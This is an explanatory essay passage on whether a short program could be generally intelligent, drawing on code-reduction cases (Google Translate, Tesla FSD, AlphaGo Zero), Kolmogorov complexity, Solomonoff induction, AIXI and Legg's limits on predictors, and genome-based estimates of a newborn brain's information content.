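Google Translate launched in 2006, and its old system translated phrase by phrase. In slides for a talk at IWSLT (2017), a workshop on spoken-language translation, Google described that system as many pieces that engineers tuned somewhat independently. Google replaced it with a single network that learned to map whole sentences to whole sentences. Google expected the project to take three years but launched the first version after about a year. The old system had also learned from translated texts, so Google replaced one kind of machine learning with another that needed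 much less hand-written code.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that human judges found 60% fewer errors on average in a test on isolated, simple sentences. According to Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, Google used the network for all Chinese-to-English translations in its apps, about 18 million a day. The post credits the launch to Google's TensorFlow library and custom chips.

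If the figure of 500 lines is accurate, those lines presumably describe the network using TensorFlow's commands. They can't include TensorFlow itself, the weights, the translated texts used for training, or the software that answers 18 million requests a day. The 500,000 lines may well have covered much more of the old system. The thousandfold reduction therefore compares two counts that include different things, and nobody knows what a consistent count would give.

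Willison quotes Eric Lehman, then an engineer at Google. Lehman had the impression that deep learning had more or less wiped out the Translate team's past advantages, and that a small start-up had beaten Google's new translator on benchmarks. The start-up evidently didn't need a decade of Google's code, which it couldn't have written in that time.

### Tesla's 300,000 lines

Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its driving software, which describe a single network trained on millions of video clips "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". That count is about 0.3% of the popular figure for all the software in a car.

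The notes refer only to driving on city streets. Tesla kept hand-written rules for motorways until the end of September 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Elon Musk claimed in 2023 that no line of code instructed the car to slow down (InsideEVs), but that was true, at most, of the new network. The car also still needed software to read its cameras and work its brakes.

Tesla Oracle (2023) describes another omission, the work of choosing training examples, which had replaced part of the work of writing driving rules. When the network made a bad decision, Tesla gave it more video of good drivers in similar situations. It used ordinary code as well as AI to select the clips from a fleet of millions of cars.

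It is hard to tell how much the change improved the driving, because Tesla hasn't published a test of the old and new software on the same roads. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Version 12* (2024) expressed early doubt that it had made a big difference. Fortune cites drivers' reports collected by a website, in which a later version went 40 miles in cities between critical interventions, up from 21. Both versions already used the network in cities, so those figures measure later progress, not the effect of removing the C++.

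### AlphaGo without human games

DeepMind's Go programs provide better evidence, although DeepMind never published a line count for them. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from millions of positions in human games, and its input included features designed by experts. AlphaGo Zero used neither. It started with random moves, played against itself, and learned from who won. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2017 that after three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee.

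Two comparisons in DeepMind's paper are properly controlled. In the first, DeepMind trained one network on human games and let another of the same design teach itself, and the self-taught network overtook the other within a day. In the second, DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's network with and without its search, the code that looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. The network rated 3,055 on the Elo scale without search and 5,185 with it. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. As with Astra, the code around the weights made a huge difference to what the system could do.

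People still had to write that search. They also gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the game.

| Rewrite | Who gives the count | Reported improvement | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, 2016 | Attributed to Jeff Dean, with no method | 60% fewer errors on simple sentences (Wu and colleagues) | TensorFlow, weights, translated texts, code to run the service |
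| Tesla version 12, 2024 | Tesla, in release notes | No published comparison of old and new | Weights, video, code to select it, motorway and vehicle software |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Nobody | 100–0 against the version that beat Lee | No count to compare |

### From one domain to many

All three rewrites support the weaker argument for short programs, that people needn't write down what a system can learn. They don't show that one short program could learn everything. Each system had a narrow task and an unusually good source of training data. Google had vast numbers of sentences with their translations, and Tesla had video of people driving. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games at no risk, with a known winner each time. There is no comparable source for learning to run a hospital.

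If every domain needed its own 500-line learner, twenty domains would use up Chollet's 10,000 lines. For a general program to stay short, the same learner has to work across domains with little new code for each. DeepMind's AlphaZero was a step in that direction. It learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, but it trained separate weights for each game and still needed to be given the rules.

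Language models are better evidence on this point, because one set of weights can add numbers, translate and answer questions about presidents. Astra's results are stronger evidence still, because the games were new to it and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed in the adapter at maximum effort. But ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people deal with has neither.

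## What can be proved about short programs

Experiments can only test programs that somebody has written, but mathematicians can prove things about all programs of a given length. A few of these proofs bear on whether a short program could be generally intelligent.

### The shortest program for a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program *p* that prints *x* and then stops. For a fixed programming language *U*,

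$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

The string 01 repeated half a million times is a million bits long, but the 20-character Python program `print("01" * 500000)` prints it, so its complexity in Python is at most 160 bits. A string that records a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of the strings can have such a program. With *c* = 20, that is less than one string in a million.

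A string can also look random yet have a short program. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives the binary digits of π as an example. A program that prints the first million digits needs only a method for calculating π and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write.

The choice of language changes *K* by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. Theorists usually ignore the constant because it doesn't grow with the string. But it matters here because Chollet's limit is a fixed 10,000 lines and an interpreter can easily be longer than that, so the dependency problem arises again.

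No program can calculate *K* for every string. Proving that no shorter program prints *x* requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop, and Turing proved that there is no general method for determining this. Upper limits are easier to find, because the length of any program that prints *x* is one.

### Forty-four bits of program

A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape. It has a few internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a rule either stops the machine or specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. A five-state machine has ten rules. Each rule has 21 options (two symbols × two directions × five states, plus stopping), so there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, five-state machines. Specifying one takes 44 bits, less than six characters of text.

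In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a machine with a given number of states can run before stopping, if it starts on a tape of 0s. The machine that runs longest is called the busy beaver. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs longer.

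| States | Bits to specify a machine | Longest run before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 6 steps |
| 3 | 22 | 21 steps |
| 4 | 33 | 107 steps |
| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 steps |
| 6 | 56 | more than 2↑↑↑5 steps |

The last entry is a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. The number of 2s in it equals the value of another tower, one of 65,536 twos. Twelve more bits of program are enough to go from a run that a laptop finishes in a moment to one whose length nobody could write down in ordinary digits.

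Machines that never stop can be just as hard to understand. One five-state machine settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The computer-checked proof that another five-state machine never stops is almost 7,000 lines long. Programmers have also built a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742, and nobody has proved it. Specifying the machine takes about 333 bits, little more than one line of code at 35 bytes a line.

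These behaviours are still simple in one sense. A record of all 47 million steps has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short simulator can reproduce it from 44 bits. Program length limits that kind of complexity, but not how long a program runs or how hard its behaviour is to predict. Like Turing's program for the Manchester computer, the busy beaver shows only that a short program can behave in complicated ways.

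### A program that runs every program

There is a quick argument that a very short program for general intelligence must exist:

1. A computer with enough time and memory could simulate a brain closely enough to behave like a person.
2. So some program of finite length behaves like a person.
3. A short program can run every program.
4. So that short program eventually runs one that behaves like a person.

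The third step works by taking turns:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
    for each of the first n programs
        run it for n steps
```

A program that never stops can't block the others, and every program eventually gets to run for any given number of steps. Given an interpreter, the code takes a few lines.

The first step is an assumption about physics. In a 1951 radio talk that Aaronson quotes, Turing conceded that people could reasonably challenge it, and mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's view that quantum mechanics makes brains impossible to predict even in theory. Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that could pass Turing's test, and the argument needs only the second. Randomness in the brain isn't an obstacle, because the program can try every possible sequence of random bits.

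The mathematician John Conway made a similar claim about his Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. Conway was certain that on a big enough grid living beings would appear and write PhD theses. Aaronson points out that if the grid is exponentially large and starts out random, the claim is trivially true, because almost any pattern will turn up somewhere by chance.

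The run-everything program has the same weakness, because it also eventually prints every possible novel and a proof of every provable theorem, mixed in with far more nonsense. Someone would have to pick out the mind from the output, and giving its position in the list takes about as many bits as writing its program. A short test for intelligence could replace the position, but the program would have to apply the test to everything it ran. If the mind's program has 10,000 lines, or 2.8 million bits, the number of programs of that length has more than 840,000 digits.

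If compute is unlimited, then, anyone who accepts the first step can trivially conclude that a short program could be intelligent. The question is interesting only if compute is limited, for example to the amount a person or company could afford.

### Prediction and planning with all programs

In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised a method that predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining the predictions of all programs. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its weight. When the next bit arrives, the method discards every program that predicted it incorrectly.

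It needs remarkably few mistakes to learn. Suppose that a program *Q* generates the sequence and that the method always goes with the majority. The weights add up to at most 1. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears, so after *k* mistakes at most 2⁻ᵏ is left. *Q* is never wrong and keeps its weight, which gives

$$2^{-|Q|} \le 2^{-k}, \quad \text{so} \quad k \le |Q|.$$

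Aaronson proves a similar limit for programs that use random numbers. If 10,000 lines of code generated everything an observer saw, Solomonoff's method would make at most 2.8 million mistakes, however long the observer watched. The limit is much less useful for predicting a person. Aaronson supposes that 10¹⁴ bits, about one per synapse, describe everything of interest about a brain. The limit would then allow 40,000 mistakes a second for 80 years.

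No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because some programs stop printing while still running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print another bit.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, extended the method from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, receives an observation and a reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its rule for choosing an action *a* in one line. With *x* for an observation together with its reward *r*, and *m* for the number of steps it looks ahead, the rule is

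$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{x_{t+m}}[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t+m})\,=\,x_{1:t+m}}2^{-|q|}.$$

The sum on the right, which is Solomonoff's, adds up the weights of all programs *q* that fit everything observed so far and lead to a particular future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that future. The remaining symbols average over what the world might do and choose the best action at each step.

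AIXI can be written in one line of notation, but Veness and colleagues treat it as a standard of ideal behaviour, not as an algorithm. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof that no agent without some randomness in its choices, not even AIXI, is sure to end up acting almost optimally in every environment. The paper's own agent, AIQI, sometimes acts at random and, under certain conditions, can come as close to optimal as its designer likes. Its pseudocode has 16 lines, but one of them calls a predictor whose hypotheses must already include the correct account of how the agent's own actions will turn out.

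Levin search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973, can actually run. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side, gives each a share of the time in proportion to 2⁻|ᵖ|, and checks whatever they print. If some program of *l* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, Levin search finds an answer within about

$$2^l \times t \text{ steps}.$$

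For a 1,000-bit program, which is three or four lines of code at 35 bytes a line, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. The 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's training would be enough to try every program of up to about 89 bits, or 11 characters, if each ran for a single step. Blind search therefore couldn't find even microgpt, and whoever writes a 10,000-line AGI will need knowledge that narrows the search. Turing likewise hoped that an experimenter's judgement would be faster than evolution.

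AIXI's planning also takes a lot of computation. Veness and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. With four actions and 24 bits of observation and reward per step, looking four steps ahead means considering up to 10³¹ futures. Their program, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces both halves of AIXI with methods that need less computation. It predicts each bit from a fixed number of recent bits instead of using all programs, and it samples some possible futures instead of listing them all.

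On a 2010 workstation, the program reached nearly optimal play on eight small problems, including a maze, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, and a poker game with three cards. It sampled between 250 and 25,000 possible futures per decision, depending on the problem. It needed 2,500 rounds of experience for the maze and 5 million for the poker game. In Pacman it learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. The program had no built-in knowledge of any of these games, although its designers adjusted a few settings for each. They thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. The results are good evidence that a general learner can be simple, but the program's abilities were far below anything people would call general intelligence.

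### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

Solomonoff's method is short and universal, but no computer can run it. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that no short program that a computer can run is nearly as general, even with unlimited time and data.

In his setting, a predictor is a program that reads the bits so far and always returns a guess about the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The proof has four steps.

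1. Take any predictor *p* and build a sequence that always does the opposite of what *p* predicts. The first bit is the opposite of the first guess, and so on:

$$x_1 = 1 - p(\text{nothing}), \quad x_2 = 1 - p(x_1), \quad x_3 = 1 - p(x_1x_2), \ \ldots$$

2. *p* is wrong about every bit, so it never learns this sequence.

3. The sequence is hardly more complex than *p*. To generate it, a program needs only a copy of *p* and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. So *K*(sequence) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a small constant.

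4. Now suppose that *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It can't learn this one, so this one must be more complex than *n*. Therefore

$$n < K(\text{sequence}) \le K(p) + c, \quad \text{and so} \quad K(p) > n - c.$$

For example, suppose *p* guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The opposite sequence is 101010…, which is very simple, yet *p* gets every bit of it wrong.

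A predictor that learns everything up to complexity *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n*. Legg also showed that a complexity of *n* plus a small extra term is enough. His construction stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that keep printing forever. It runs all the programs until that many have printed enough bits, then follows one that matches the data. The stored number takes about *n* bits, and there is no general method for finding it.

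Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) find the same trade-off in a different framework in *Universal probability-free prediction*. They can construct a universal prediction system, which makes at most a constant multiple of the errors of any other, but only by dropping the requirement that a computer can always work out its predictions.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem means that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg's second result is that these include every true statement of the form "this program learns every sequence up to complexity *n*", once *n* is large enough. If one could be proved, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the predictor. The search program needs only the axioms and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. It would therefore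 be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the fact that such predictors have no short description. Legg estimates that this limit starts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and language.

He concludes that beyond some level of generality, work on prediction has to be mainly experimental, as most machine learning already is. The theorem still allows someone to write and test a very general predictor, but they couldn't prove how general it was.

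### How much the theorem rules out

A 10,000-line program can have a complexity of up to 2.8 million bits, and Legg's proof does not rule out such a program learning every sequence up to about that complexity. Nobody has shown that general intelligence needs more. The theorem applies to the whole predictor, including any weights it starts with, so a predictor that starts with a terabyte of trained weights may be extremely complex even if its code is short.

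The sequences in the proof are also adversarial, because each depends on the particular predictor it defeats. The weather doesn't depend on a forecaster's program in this way. An opponent in a game might do the opposite of what a program predicts, if it had a copy of the program and time to run it, so the objection is weaker for a system that has to deal with rivals.

A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. Legg gives the example of a long random string followed by nothing but 0s. The sequence is as complex as the string, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it after some early mistakes. A slightly better program can learn any sequence that repeats a block, even if the block is a million random bits. This is closer to how people learn. A doctor learns thousands of facts that no theory would have predicted, and the learning method doesn't have to contain them.

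The strongest reply is another of Legg's theorems, which shows that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first one whose output matches the bits seen so far. By the 200th bit the limit is about 10⁶⁰ steps, so the predictor can fail only on sequences that take an enormous amount of computation to produce, and the physical world probably contains none of these.

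That predictor is even slower than the sequences it learns. If predictors have to be fast, the same problem returns, because a program can run any fast predictor and output the opposite of each guess. Reversing a guess takes almost no time, so the program runs nearly as fast as the predictor and generates a sequence that the predictor gets entirely wrong. Legg thought that a realistic theory would have to limit the computing time of both programs and also account for how quickly a predictor learns, which makes the mathematics much harder. His theorem shows that no short program can learn everything, but it gives little reason to think that a short program can't learn what people learn.

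### Where the complexity of weights comes from

Kolmogorov complexity also gives a way to divide the credit for a trained model between its code and its data. Training is a calculation. Anyone with the code, the data and a record of every random choice could repeat it and get the same weights. Joining these three pieces into one program gives

$$K(\text{weights}) \le K(\text{code}) + K(\text{data}) + K(\text{random choices}) + c.$$

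More generally, Finzi and colleagues state that a calculation can't add more complexity than its own program contains.

microgpt is small enough to check. Its 4,192 weights take up 33.5 KB at eight bytes each. The 200 lines of code come to about 7 KB and the 1,000 names used in training to another 7 KB, while the random choices all follow from one short number in the code. Someone who wanted to send the trained weights to a friend with Python could send 14 KB instead of 33.5 KB and let the friend run the training.

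At the other end of the scale is Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives it about a trillion weights and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text. At one byte per weight and about four bytes per token, the sizes are roughly:

| | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights | 1 TB |
| Training text | 62 TB |
| Training code, if it had 10,000 lines | 0.35 MB |

The data are so large that the inequality puts no useful limit on the weights, but it does limit the code's share of them. Suppose that only 1% of the weight file, or 10 GB, is incompressible information. Code of 0.35 MB could supply at most about 0.0035% of that. Adding Python and PyTorch at their full installed size, about 350 MB together, would still leave more than 9.6 GB that must have come from the data or the random choices. Moonshot's real training code may well be much longer than 10,000 lines,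 but it would need to be thousands of times longer to supply a substantial share.

Random choices usually add little complexity. A model's starting weights look random, but a program normally generates them from a single short number. Small rounding differences do introduce randomness when thousands of chips add up numbers in varying order. This noise can make the weights more complex without making the model any better. A terabyte of coin tosses would have the highest possible complexity for its size and no skill, so a large *K*, like a large line count, isn't evidence of capability.

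### Skill without data

The inequality seems to fail for systems that learn by playing against themselves. AlphaZero, like AlphaGo Zero before it, used no human games, so the data term is zero. Its weights can't be much more complex than its learning code, the rules of the game and a short random seed combined. Yet the weights take up megabytes, and AlphaZero plays better than any person.

The inequality still holds, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. A player who knows the rules but plays badly needs more calculation rather than more data, and self-play supplies it. AlphaZero looks ahead from each position and usually finds a better move than its network would choose alone. The training code then adjusts the network to favour that move and to predict who won. The improved network makes the next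 search stronger, and the weights gradually store the results of a huge amount of searching.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data. They tested it on cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to each cell's neighbours. There are only 256 rules of the basic type, so one byte can specify any of them. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells would look after 48 steps, and the results differed widely between rules of the same length. The models learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as they got more compute, which indicates a lot of structure to learn.

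A learner with limited compute may even need a larger program than the one that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues use a murder mystery as an example. A writer can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues to name the murderer. They think it likely, but haven't proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much larger the best model for a given compute budget can be than the program that produced the data. If they're right, a mind might need a very large store of learned concepts even in a world with very simple laws, because it wouldn't have enough compute to work everything out from those laws. A short learning program with a very large number of weights would then be normal.

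Self-play can work out only what follows from the rules in the code, however much compute it uses. The rules of chess don't imply any French vocabulary or the side effects of a drug. A system has to get such facts from data, as a child does. The human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and contains no French. A developer could instead write a simulator of the world for the system to practise in, but the simulator would have to contain those facts, and its length would count as part of the code.

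## The human genome as evidence

The human brain is the only system that everybody accepts as generally intelligent, and it grows from a single cell with a fixed amount of DNA. If that DNA is something like the source code of a newborn mind, its size gives some idea of how long such code has to be. The usual estimate is about a million lines, which is a hundred times Chollet's limit and a hundredth of the figure often quoted for a car's software. This estimate depends on several assumptions that are hard to check.

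### From base pairs to lines

DNA is a chain of four chemical units called bases, and choosing one of four takes two bits. The bases come in pairs, but each base determines its partner, so a pair counts once. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, from 2022, gives 3.055 billion base pairs without the Y chromosome. With it, the total is about 3.1 billion, so the genome takes up

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 775 \text{ MB},$$

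or 22 million lines at 35 bytes each. A person has two copies, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little.

Most of this DNA probably has no function. A mutation in a useful stretch tends to harm the animal, so natural selection removes it, while mutations elsewhere accumulate. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) compared the genomes of pairs of mammals and looked for stretches with fewer insertions and deletions than expected by chance. They estimated that 8.2% of the human genome, or about 64 MB, is currently under this kind of selection.

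Earlier studies put the share anywhere from 3% to 15%. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports a newer estimate of at least 11.6%, from a comparison of 240 mammals. ENCODE, a project that catalogued biochemical activity in DNA, arrived at about 80% by counting any stretch that showed activity in at least one of its tests. Rands and colleagues object that this makes the answer depend on which tests the researchers chose.

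Only part of the functional DNA concerns the brain, and nobody has a good estimate of how much. Most genes are active somewhere in the brain, but many of them do jobs that every cell needs.

| Share of the genome that counts | Size | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 775 MB | 22 million |
| 80% (ENCODE) | 620 MB | 18 million |
| 15% | 116 MB | 3.3 million |
| 11.6% (newer mammal comparison) | 83 MB | 2.4 million |
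| 8.2% (Rands and colleagues) | 64 MB | 1.8 million |
| 3% | 23 MB | 660,000 |
| Half of the 8.2% | 32 MB | 910,000 |
| A tenth of the 8.2% | 6.4 MB | 180,000 |

The highest figure is about 120 times the lowest. The estimate would fall to Chollet's 10,000 lines only if about 1/180 of the functional DNA mattered for intelligence.

The conversion to lines is also unreliable. Source code is repetitive, and an ordinary compression program usually shrinks it to a quarter of its size or less. Functional DNA compresses much less well. If a line holds about nine bytes of information, every number in the last column should be four times as high.

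### Kurzweil's million lines

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used the genome to argue that the brain is simpler than people think. Myers quotes a 2010 press report of the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Kurzweil started with 800 million bytes and said lossless compression could reduce them to 50 million. He assigned half of that to the brain and counted those 25 million bytes as a million lines of code. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, published by Edge, he put the useful information in the whole genome at 23 million bytes, about the same as the other version's figure for the brain alone.

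The compression step is doubtful. Kurzweil justified it by the genome's many repeats, such as the Alu sequence, which occurs hundreds of thousands of times. But *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome* gives the repetitive share of the complete genome as 53.9%, so deleting all the repeats would still leave 357 MB, seven times Kurzweil's figure. Old copies of a repeat have also picked up different mutations, which lossless compression has to record so that every base can be restored exactly.

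His figure of 50 million bytes is nevertheless close to the selection estimate of 64 MB. It makes more sense as a guess at how much DNA has a function than as the size of a compressed file. The half he assigned to the brain also seems to be his own guess.

### What Myers and Kurzweil each establish

P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, rejected the premise that the brain's design is in the genome. In his words, "The genome is not the program; it's the data." He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools with some conditional logic that controls when cells use them. A brain develops because cells respond to each other and to their surroundings.

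One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. Three bases specify each amino acid, so its gene takes up 138 bytes, and Myers estimated that Kurzweil's compression would leave about 12. Biologists had to discover by experiment, rather than from the sequence, that RHEB activates one group of proteins and inhibits another. Myers added that nobody could yet calculate how a protein folds from its sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem for single proteins by 2020, but knowing a protein's shape still isn't enough to determine all its functions.

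*Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) quotes a reply in which Kurzweil denied that he had proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from its genome. He was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, and the genome was one of several arguments he made against them. He also argued from repetition in the brain, saying that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

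Myers answered that the amount of information in the genome doesn't limit the amount in the brain, because development keeps adding more. He compared using the genome this way to counting the transistors in an Intel chip to measure the information in Microsoft Word. He accepted that the cortex is repetitive but said each neuron is also unique in ways the genome doesn't specify.

Kolmogorov complexity helps to sort this out. As with a trained model's weights, the complexity of a newborn's brain can't be much more than that of everything that went into making it:

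$$K(\text{newborn brain}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{egg cell and womb}) + K(\text{chance events}) + c.$$

Interactions between cells, however intricate, add nothing to the right-hand side if they follow from what is already there. Kurzweil is right about this, against Myers. The chip is a poor analogy for development because programmers outside the chip wrote Word. It is a better analogy for education, and Kurzweil's limit doesn't apply to what people learn after birth.

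Myers is right that the genome isn't the only source of information for building a brain. Chance accounts for many of the differences between neurons, but it probably doesn't matter much for the length of a program. Identical twins' brains differ in detail and both work, so a program could use any random numbers. The egg cell and womb are harder to dismiss, but Myers doesn't estimate how much information they supply.

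His practical argument is also the stronger one. Running the genome as a program would require simulating the chemistry of billions of cells, which is far beyond any computer. An AI developer would instead write a different program with similar abilities, and the genome's length sets no firm limit on the length of that program. It might be shorter, because it wouldn't need instructions for building organs such as the liver, or longer, because a gene's protein folds through physical forces without extra instructions, whereas a programmer might have to write code for whatever that protein does.

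### Zador's bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, compared the genome with the brain's wiring instead of with software. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 connections. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that a full list of connections would take

$$10^{14} \times 37 \text{ bits} = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}.$$

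A list of the brain's connections would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if every base helped to describe the brain. So the genome must contain rules for growing the wiring rather than a list of it. Zador calls this restriction the genomic bottleneck.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, unlike the human genome, is large enough to list which neurons connect. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a table of their connections takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

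A very short rule can specify the connections among any number of neurons. Zador's simplest example is "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which makes a grid. The grid probably wouldn't do anything interesting, and Zador thinks the rules for a real brain have to contain much more, because many animals can do complicated things soon after birth. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

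In other cases the genome supplies a structure that experience fills in. Some cells in a rat's brain fire only when the rat is in a particular place. They form a map the first time a pup explores, but the pup has to learn each new place. Zador describes two nested loops, in which evolution shapes the wiring rules over many generations and learning adjusts the connections within one lifetime.

This is evidence against an extreme version of Turing's blank notebook, but it is compatible with a fairly short program. Even 6 MB can hold many built-in assumptions, though a programmer would need a long time to write them all by hand.

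### Neural networks from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works before any training. They used one neural network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. Each neuron in the larger network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights of the larger network.

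The training repeats three steps:

1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights as well as it can.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's version and start again.

After 500 rounds on the image tasks, the researchers tested large networks that came straight from the small one.

| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Score before further training | Ordinary trained network |
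|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photos in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | close to trained level | no percentage |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | close to trained level | no percentage |

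Random guessing scores 10% on both image tasks. The score on the digits fell to that level when the researchers shuffled the generated weights, so the small network had encoded more than the typical size of a weight.

The compressed networks started with a higher score but didn't learn faster. On the photos, their learning curves matched those of ordinary networks from the same score onwards. Compression sometimes helped with a new task. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer from the photo network to one for reading house numbers, the new network reached 50% after 3.2 passes through the data with generated weights and 4.8 with the original ones. The simulated cheetah often learned to slide on its back or tumble on its head, but with compressed networks it ran normally and adapted faster to stronger gravity. However, compression slightly slowed learning when networks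 went from digits to pictures of clothes.

The experiments show that a small genome can hold a useful innate skill. They are weaker evidence that it can hold a general learner, since each small network stored the solution to one narrow task. The compression is also far below the human brain's factor of 600,000, although a brain doesn't need every connection in place at birth. The method also copies what the large network has learned into the genome, which evolution can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues accept that this is biologically unrealistic.

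Other researchers have tried different kinds of rules. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) also starts from the bottleneck. Its method builds the weights from a small table of interactions between genes, according to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025). The 2025 paper also describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, whose rules give the probability that one type of cell connects to another. They searched for good rules with an evolutionary method and got networks that could control movement without training, so copying learned weights isn't essential. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version of the bottleneck in which the genome specifies a range for each weight and the value within that range is random.

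Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the connections between copies of a module. One task was to determine whether the last *n* bits of a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, for every *n* up to some limit. Each increase in the limit adds another copy of the module and, with 80 neurons per module, 80², or 6,400, connections from the previous copy. The number of trained values grew with each copy when the researchers trained these connections directly, but stayed nearly constant when they used the generating network. The resulting networks still solved the task for all lengths up to 40. This supports Kurzweil's point about repetition, at least for a task that suits repeated modules.

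### What the genome leaves out

A genome does nothing without a cell to read it. Every human egg inherits working machinery from an earlier cell, which it uses to copy DNA and make proteins. In software terms, this machinery is a dependency. The genome contains instructions for making most of the machinery's parts, but following them takes machinery that already works, much as compiling a compiler's source code takes a working compiler.

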